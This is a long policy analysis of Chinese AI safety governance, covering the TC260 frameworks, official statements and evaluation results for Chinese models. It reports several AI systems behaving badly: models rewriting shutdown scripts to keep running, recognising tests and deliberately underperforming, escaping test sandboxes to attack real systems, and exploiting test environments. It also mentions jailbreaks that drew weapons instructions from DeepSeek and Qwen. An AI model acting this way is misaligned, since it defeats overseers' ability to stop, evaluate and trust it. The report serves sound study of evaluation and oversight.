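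The timing of K3's release is also consistent with a private check. Officials had eleven days between the launch and the publication of the weights to question the model or ask Moonshot to wait. Lily Ottinger, also of ChinaTalk, thought the delay might mean that Chinese laboratories were paying more attention to dangerous abilities. Moonshot could equally have had commercial or technical reasons for the delay. Both ChinaTalk pieces appeared before 27 July, so they cannot rule out a check in the final days.

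Silence therefore does not prove that nobody checked K3. But even frequent informal contact would be a weak way to catch a dangerous model, because officials would learn mostly what the developer already knows and chooses to tell them. Ottinger said Chinese researchers had given her the impression that they would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, partly because they were short of computing power. A company with that attitude might never test for biological or cyber abilities, and could then honestly tell the CAC that it had found nothing alarming.

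## What do Chinese official documents say about catastrophic risks?

Chinese official documents warn about both biological weapons and loss of control, and the warnings have grown more detailed since 2024. The most detailed are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that TC260 has published in three versions, one each September. President Xi Jinping and CAC officials have also spoken publicly about AI escaping human control. But companies do not have to follow the framework, and none of these documents or statements requires them to test for either danger before launching an AI service.

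### Version 1.0 (2024)

TC260's draft filing standard omitted an earlier sentence on biological weapons and self-replication. Four months later, TC260 published the first version of the framework, which covered both subjects at greater length.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes biological misuse much as evaluators of AI models do. It warns that AI could greatly lower the ability non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". On this view, the important question is how much further a beginner could get with the model than without it, which the filing test does not measure.

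The drafters recommended that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training, and that providers remove features people might abuse and get better at tracing how people end up using their systems. The advice on training data is stricter than the filing standard, under which a paper on making a virus more contagious counts as acceptable training data. Tracing is impractical once a developer has published its model's weights.

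Loss of control was the last risk in the catalogue, listed under "ethical risks" with a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The drafters saw a risk that AI would acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Evaluators can test for self-replication, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

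The same catalogue includes ideological security, "cognitive warfare", leaks of business secrets and foreign export restrictions on chips, without ranking them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles. That is fair for the passage on loss of control but a little harsh on the weapons passage, which came with recommendations a developer could act on.

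### Version 2.0 (2025)

TC260 expanded the weapons passage in the second version. The Carnegie Endowment's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the passage's warning of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means the spread of dangerous knowledge, not an AI system escaping its operators. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

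The drafters also warned that terrorists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering. One of the countermeasures was to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which TC260 had already recommended a year earlier. That measure alone would not prevent this, because a model could look up a laboratory method that it hadn't learned in training.

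Version 2.0 of the framework adds a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, a risk that previously came at the end of the risk list. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new principle a "major leap" in governance logic. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and asks for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested an emergency stop, which it described as "circuit breakers and one-click control".

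An emergency stop works only while the operator controls the computers running the system. It would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere, which was the danger in version 1.0, or copies of an open model on other people's machines. TC260 discussed open models in version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. The drafters feared that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". They proposed a stronger assessment of how flaws pass from one model to the next, but Sheehan and Singer found this remedy unsatisfying.

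The other major addition was a system for grading risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, there are five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on three factors:

- the setting in which people use the system
- how intelligent the system is
- how widely people use it

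The second factor differs from filing, which does not consider how capable a model is. Under the grading system, an unreleased frontier model used by 200 engineers would rate low on scale but very high on intelligence, so regulators could place it at a high level if they gave intelligence enough weight.

It is uncertain whether they will. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard, but the standard's title, as SESEC gives it, refers to grading AI *applications*. A model with no fixed application may not fit easily into such a standard. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system itself as still high-level, "a bit bureaucratic" and for regulators in each sector to adapt.

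As *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out, TC260's framework covers both weapons and loss of control and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, which implies that China had none yet. A year later, version 3.0 still calls for people to "actively study" such guidelines (积极研究).

### Version 3.0 (2026)

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, the organisations that helped write it included the data and technology support centre of the CAC, the agency in charge of filing.

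The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is already showing a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速), in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. It adds that people need to be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The 2024 version of the framework described uncontrollable AI as a future possibility.

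The new version also adds threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) to the list of harms that call for timely action. Version 1.0 covered national security, the public interest and individual rights.

Much of the material on loss of control now appears near the top of the risk catalogue, as a flaw in the models themselves. TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its true abilities or refuse users' instructions. In a box beside this passage, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. Some noticed that they were in a test and, to get a better result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke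 out of an isolated environment and intruded into real external systems to raise their test scores. The last kind of incident closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier.

The drafters see safety problems with both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair all the copies at once. Open releases leave the same gap in the filing system. A closed model's safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit because only the developer can see the rules they follow.

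The largest structural change concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In an interview on 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world. TC260 therefore gave agents and robots their own entries in the catalogue. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task could overstep the rules, form an intention to attack on its own and, in a severe case, cause a large cyber incident without warning.

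Appendix 2 is a risk-management framework for agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, compares it to personnel management. An organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

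These controls are sensible, and clearing leftover processes directly affects whether people can shut a system down. They would work best against an agent that makes mistakes or oversteps its instructions. They would be weaker against a model that hides what it is doing, as in the incidents TC260 cites, because a person can approve or refuse only the actions the agent submits for approval. They would also do little about biological misuse, where the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants.

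Appendix 1 sets out the grading principles. According to OhmyNews, it keeps the five levels and adds a system of detailed rules for each industry.

### Testing in version 3.0

Two officials from bodies that helped draft version 3.0 discussed testing on state media. One of them, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, is quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website. He described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. He also said that the content and scope of tests should change with the technology and that testing should run through the whole process.

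The third-party verification and repeated testing that Li described would both improve on filing, which leaves companies to reassess updated models themselves. But he did not say which abilities to test for.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail testing is the closest of the three to catastrophic risk, since guardrails stop a model from answering dangerous requests, but it measures only whether the model refuses. None of the three tests would show what a model knows about pathogens or whether it would try to avoid a shutdown.

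The incidents in version 3.0 point to a difficulty for any regulator that wants to add such tests. Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 difficult virology questions correctly, but recognises the test and answers only 30 correctly. Evaluators would conclude that it knew too little to be dangerous. In a content test, a model that changed its behaviour in this way would behave unusually well while officials were watching. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour poses new challenges for the effectiveness of safety evaluations. If the CAC introduced a catastrophic-risk test, a reassuring result would therefore be weaker evidence than an alarming one, and testers would also need ways to detect deliberate underperformance.

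Version 2.0 calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", as Sheehan and Singer highlighted. They also noted that the science of measuring AI safety was immature in China and elsewhere. According to Wang Zhiwei, China still lacked important parts of such a system a year later.

### The legal force of the warnings

The framework is one of several official statements about AI risk, which vary widely in how much they require.

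| Document or statement | Date | Legal force | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Law | The state, in general terms |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Government plan | Government bodies |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (the filing standard) | In force since November 2025 | Recommended standard | In practice, companies that file |
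| Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Nobody |
| TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | Nobody |
| Xi Jinping's speech | July 2026 | Speech | Nobody directly |
| Wang Lihong's warning | 1 September 2026 | Speech | Nobody directly |

The Cybersecurity Law is the strongest of these instruments, but its AI clause is one of the vaguest. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, and it gives companies no specific duty. It matters for catastrophic risk because regulators could cite it if they later wrote a rule on dangerous abilities.

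The National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI *anquan* incidents, mainly governs how officials prepare for and respond to emergencies. It does not set conditions for launching a service. TC260's emergency guidelines, published in the same month as version 2.0 of the framework, also cover how companies should handle incidents in their generative AI services. A fast response could limit the damage from an agent that attacks other computers, but it would do less about a virus that someone has already released.

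Official Chinese texts that are more specific about catastrophic risk are less binding. Of the instruments in the table, only the filing standard is directly connected to launch, and it covers neither danger.

The framework is not mandatory, but companies could still be held to it in practice, as they are to the recommended filing standard. Asked on state television how companies would be made to act on it, Wen said regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising them, according to 杭州网. The law does not appear to stop a CAC official from asking a company during filing how it has dealt with the dangers in version 3.0. But to refuse launches consistently, the official would need a specific test and a threshold, like the question banks and pass marks in the filing standard.

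### Statements by Xi Jinping and other officials

Xi Jinping raised the risk of losing control of AI in a speech to an international AI gathering in July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo leaves out speeches that suggest otherwise.

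Version 3.0's principle on loss of control clearly draws on Xi's remarks. It sets the same four requirements in the same order and shares his aim of preventing abuse and malicious use. Chinese drafters often repeat a leader's phrases, so the overlap does not prove that they had changed their minds about the danger, but it gives officials political cover to work on loss of control. Neither Xi's quoted remarks nor the principle includes a test before launch.

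The statement most closely connected to the filing system came from Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC. On 1 September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside. She was describing recent events at American companies. According to researchers cited in the report, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the danger is not confined to foreign models.

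Officials have been less direct about biological weapons. On 15 September, the day after version 3.0 came out, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make them. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China took AI's various risks seriously and pointed to the new framework. He did not discuss biological weapons. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him in English on safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". Spokespeople often avoid direct answers, so his reply is weak evidence about what the government thinks.

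Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a more revealing list in a government magazine that month. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his six main risks from AI:

1. harm to political security, through fake videos, rumours and "cognitive warfare"
2. more powerful cyberattacks
3. large-scale leaks of secrets
4. foreign monopolies over AI technology
5. strain on the way the state governs society
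6. changes in warfare

Chen's list omits both biological misuse and loss of control. His ministry handles counterespionage and political security, so the list would lean toward those concerns in any case. Still, the omissions suggest that catastrophic risks, except perhaps cyberattacks, are not yet a top priority for one of the most powerful parts of the Chinese state.

### Growing concern or a low priority?

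Sheehan and Singer see the framework as a sign of growing concern. They note that the drafters of version 2.0 included leading government-linked technical organisations, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so the text reflects more than the opinion of a few specialists. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote in an official series of expert explainers that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun's praise for the new principle likewise appeared on the CAC's website. Experts writing for official outlets have reason to present the framework as important, and Sheehan and Singer treat the explainers as an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

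Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's audience is mostly domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to work on Chinese standards. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event. The framework also serves diplomacy. TC260 issues it in English as well as Chinese, and wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. The Foreign Ministry used version 3.0 the day after its release, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States. The two purposes are compatible, and repeating a warning to foreign audiences makes it harder to ignore at home.

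Sheehan and Singer also predicted that China would turn the framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. This seems to be happening for agents. Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that covers loss of control, and work has begun on a mandatory safety standard. The official signals reviewed here include no comparable step on biological misuse. The framework has included passages on weapons since its first version, but the filing standard that TC260 completed in the meantime does not address them.

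Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. The evidence that China is aware of catastrophic risks is stronger than the evidence that it prioritises them. TC260 calls innovation the first priority in both versions 1.0 and 3.0, and a state-linked Chinese think tank has ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the top priority, and OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 still includes ideological security, cognitive warfare and foreign export controls.

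The framework lists ideological security alongside biological risks, but it does not rank one above the other, and a government can worry about both. The binding and near-binding rules are better evidence of priorities. Under those rules, political content can stop a launch, while biological weapons have appeared only in guidance, since May 2024.

Recent incidents may explain why Chinese officials have responded differently to the two catastrophic risks. AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and officials responded with specific warnings and a plan for a mandatory standard. No comparable incident has involved AI and a pathogen. If Chinese regulators generally wait for an incident before they write binding rules, they may add loss of control to the launch test before biological misuse, even though biological misuse would be easier to add.

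## How are dangerous abilities tested, and how do Chinese models score?

Evaluators test for dangerous abilities in three main ways. They ask a model hard questions about a dangerous field, give it a long task on isolated computers, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. All three measure what the model can do, whereas the filing test measures which answers it gives.

Published results suggest that the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones at hacking, already know a lot of biology, and stop refusing many harmful requests when testers try to get around their safeguards. Most of these results come from institutes outside the filing system, and very few come from the developers.

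### Knowledge questions

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it an exam. Evaluators write questions on a subject such as virology, often multiple-choice, and compare the model's score with that of human experts. Zhang and colleagues mention two such exams for biology. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench tests practical research skills such as reading figures and planning experiments.

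A raw score can overstate or understate what a model knows. If each question has four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A model that knows every answer but refuses half the questions will score 50%, because an automatic marker counts refusals as wrong answers. A model may also have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score shows only that it remembers the answers.

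Even a score free of these errors shows only that the model has the knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting. This doesn't show that a beginner could turn the answers into successful laboratory work. An exam that most frontier models pass also can't distinguish the more dangerous ones. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes a warning from the second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

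A low score is often more useful than a high one. If a model fails basic questions even when performing at its best, it probably can't help a beginner much, so evaluators can save the expensive tests for models that do well.

### Tasks in a closed environment

To test hacking and loss-of-control abilities, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, then watch what it does over many steps on computers cut off from the internet. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators record how far the model gets, so they can see progress even when it doesn't finish.

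AISI takes a similar approach to self-replication with its benchmark RepliBench, which measures separate skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining money and computing power. In tests in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at these early stages than at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

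These tests can exaggerate the danger because the environment is easier than the real world. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers built in. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built a harder benchmark, PACEbench, with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. AI Safety in China reports that the seven frontier models the researchers tested in 2025 could exploit some simple, isolated weaknesses but did much worse on the larger networks. None got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website.

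They can also understate it, because the result depends on the model's tools, its instructions and how long it is allowed to work. A model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one.

### Trials with and without AI help

The risk of biological misuse depends on how much a model helps a person, so the most direct test is an experiment with people. Evaluators randomly split volunteers without specialist training into two groups. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, but only one can use the model. The difference between the groups' success rates is called uplift.

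The leading developers have built their thresholds around this idea. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift". On this view, a model reaches a critical threshold when it gives people without expertise specialised knowledge and troubleshooting help they would otherwise lack.

Small trials often can't show whether a model helps people complete a task. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 9 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to +21.5 points, so the model might have helped a lot or not at all. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take about 365 people in each group. The developer might release a better model before evaluators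 could recruit and train that many people.

A trial's average result can also hide the greatest risk, because one capable and determined person could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the volunteers are unlikely to include anyone like that. The stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one, and evaluators can't check without doing something dangerous.

Developers therefore often have to act without a clear answer. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This rule is cautious because it puts the burden on developers to show that a model is safe. None of the tests of Chinese models described below was a controlled trial of such help, so their biology results are evidence of what the models know rather than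 how much they help novices.

### Weak tests and models that recognise a test

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators have to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that developers' safety policies call for evaluations designed to do this, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment. In practice, evaluators give the model good tools and enough time, and remove the safeguards that would make it refuse.

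An evaluator who skips this work will get a reassuringly low score with little effort. A company that must test its own model as a condition of launch would have a commercial reason to stop trying once the score was low enough.

The harder problem, which TC260 raised in version 3.0 of its framework, is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found from test logs that the model often showed signs of recognising two well-known benchmarks, one on harmful behaviour by agents and one on resisting shutdown, and advised caution in interpreting those results.

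Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle and do something it would not do in real use. The logs can show that the model recognized the test, but not how it would have behaved if it hadn't.

Concordia AI also found that the model tended to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended. Such shortcuts make a score misleading, but they are also the kind of behaviour that tests for loss of control are meant to detect.

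### Yellow lines and red lines

A test score is useful to a regulator only if there is a rule for how to respond to it. The best-developed Chinese proposal for such rules is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a voluntary template for developers.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an unacceptable risk, so every model falls into one of three zones:

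| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

For biology, Zhang and colleagues quote a red line of "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". For loss of control, the Laboratory's red-line tests cover areas such as whether a model can copy itself, deceive its supervisors, or carry out AI research outside their control. These abilities would come before a disaster, so a developer could cross a line and still have time to respond.

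The framework also applies throughout a model's life. Before development, developers are supposed to predict the model's abilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to the computing power and data used in training. They are then supposed to test the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The first step would cover the training period, which filing does not.

Zhang and colleagues argue that pairing red lines with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench directly links measuring abilities to planning for emergencies. For biology, the link is less direct, because the red line concerns how hard it is for people to obtain a dangerous agent, while the benchmarks measure what the model knows. Evaluators still have to judge how much a model with a given score makes obtaining an agent easier, and two careful evaluators could disagree.

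In a technical report, also from 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to recent frontier models and put all of them in the green and yellow zones. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were yellow. For biology and chemistry, the Laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

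The Laboratory's 2026 report added 17 complex hacking scenarios to PACEbench. It also found that reasoning models had become much better at persuasion, and that making 1–5% of a model's data untruthful was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. The filing standard allows up to 4% of manually inspected training items to contain prohibited content. The two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different kinds of data, but the finding suggests that a tolerance of a few percent, though reasonable for offensive language, might be too high for data that affects a model's honesty.

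The same report covers agents that change after release by adding to their own memory and tools. These changes can happen without the developer updating the model, so a single test before launch would miss them.

### Results on hacking

Hacking is the best-tested danger in Chinese models, partly because evaluators can measure it safely on their own computers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared several models in November 2025, shortly after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives CAISI's figures for the percentage of tasks each model solved on two hacking benchmarks.

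| Model | Developer | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (open weights) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 65.6 | 73.5 |

The best Chinese score on both CVE-Bench and Cybench roughly doubled in 2025, from R1 to K2 Thinking. Models rank differently on the two benchmarks. K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open model on CVE-Bench but lost to it on Cybench, and Claude Opus 4 came first on one and third on the other. A legal threshold based on a single hacking benchmark would therefore be partly arbitrary.

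The next evaluations found a persistent but moderate lag. In its May evaluation, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to a summary on the technology site Doolpa, *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The site adds that DeepSeek had previously contested CAISI's choice of benchmarks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models on hacking had shrunk that year. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, but AISI does not compete with them.

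The most detailed test of a recent Chinese model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 through "The Last Ones" ten times. They also gave it ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on recent weaknesses in the software that runs web code in Chrome.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
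| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained the most serious level of control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

K3 was clearly behind, but it was ahead of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and scored 24% on ExploitBench, while K3 scored 32%.

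K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes' preliminary conclusion was that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench because of how the model was hosted.

The evaluators also tested the American closed models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most those models could do. K3 kept its own safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores are therefore a reasonably fair comparison of ability, but they understate K3's risk relative to the American models, because an ordinary user of K3 gets something close to what the evaluators tested.

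The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot put the weights online. Two foreign governments thus learned something useful about the model's dangerous abilities during the same short period when observers saw no sign of a Chinese check. The assessment covered only hacking, and a serious biology evaluation would take longer.

Chinese institutes have also tested whether models can be misused for hacking. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It released ratings in July 2025 and a fuller account that November. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

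According to *AI Safety in China*, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAICT's figure for non-experts comes close to measuring uplift, but the account in the newsletter ChinAI includes no comparison group, so readers cannot tell how many of the same people could have found working code with a search engine. The test is still the clearest evidence that a Chinese state institute already evaluates models for help with a catastrophic kind of misuse. However, outsiders will find it hard to use because, according to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of the test results it reports.

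Hacking ability also has legitimate uses. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. A threshold that kept every capable hacking model off the market would also take tools away from defenders.

### Results on biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. The most thorough test is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but Concordia AI agreed on its fee in advance, designed and ran the tests itself, and gave DeepSeek no power to revise the findings.

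The model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Concordia AI concluded that it might lower the knowledge barrier for certain tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It named biology and hacking as the main misuse concerns. In all five areas tested (hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models. The comparison included Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

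If DeepSeek's model is weaker than the best open models and still passes human baselines, the stronger open models probably know at least as much biology. An uplift trial would measure whether that knowledge gives a beginner real help. Exam results don't measure this, so they can support little more than the Laboratory's "could not rule out" conclusion.

Concordia AI has tracked the same risks over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives each model a Risk Index in each area. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that in the year before the platform published its first report in late 2025, the highest index among frontier models rose by 38% for biology, 31% for hacking, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index reflects safeguards as well as ability, and the GPT and Claude families scored consistently low in all four areas despite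 being among the most capable.

The platform's second version came out on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a "key threshold", a far larger rise than the first report found. Part of the rise may come from the change of version, if Concordia AI introduced harder or more sensitive tests. But a rise that large in less than a year would be worrying even if the change in method explained half of it.

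### Results on loss of control

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 showed only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12% when tested with them.

The 40% figure is uncertain because the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, but it can't be dismissed. An operator needs a shutdown command to work every time, and a rate of 12% would be unacceptable in other safety systems. The result is tolerable for now because the model is poor at replicating itself, so an operator who could not stop it with a script could still switch off the computer.

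In May 2026, Concordia AI summarized its first-quarter monitoring report as showing that misuse safeguards had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One possible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions by showing it examples, whereas nobody has an equally simple method for making an agent accept correction during a long task.

The closest thing to a real incident involving a Chinese model came in August 2026, when Kimi K3 bypassed the AISI test environment. Reuters gave no details of what K3 did or how far it got, and Moonshot did not respond to its questions. The incident shows that testing a model can itself be dangerous, so whoever tests strong agents needs very secure computers.

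### What the results show about filed services

Many of these models also power public services of the kind that must file in China. For several reasons, though, a bad test result does not necessarily mean the filing system failed.

Outside testers usually test the model through a programming interface or from downloaded weights, often without the filters that surround a public chatbot. In the DeepSeek assessment, the model's safety score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when attackers adapted their methods to its defences. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A filed service with similar guardrails would therefore be much safer than the bare model.

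The filing test also covers the model without those guardrails, however, because the 90% pass mark and one of the officials' test accounts both exclude the company's outer filters. The larger difference is that nobody in the standard procedure keeps rewording a question until the model complies. A company could honestly report that its model refused 95% of the test questions, and the model could still lose half its safety score to a determined attacker.

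Researchers at the China Media Project ran an informal test in conditions closer to those of the public product. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how they used a simple technique to bypass the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max in English. In about five minutes, they obtained what they considered accurate instructions for making explosives, drugs, poisons and a biological agent. They ran some of the tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filters were presumably running. By comparison, some of the models AISI had tested took up to seven hours to break.

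The researchers didn't give a success rate, and accurate text about a weapon isn't enough to make one. The public version may also have changed since the test. But the test used DeepSeek's website, which is a service for the public, so the result didn't come from testing a bare model without the service's filters.

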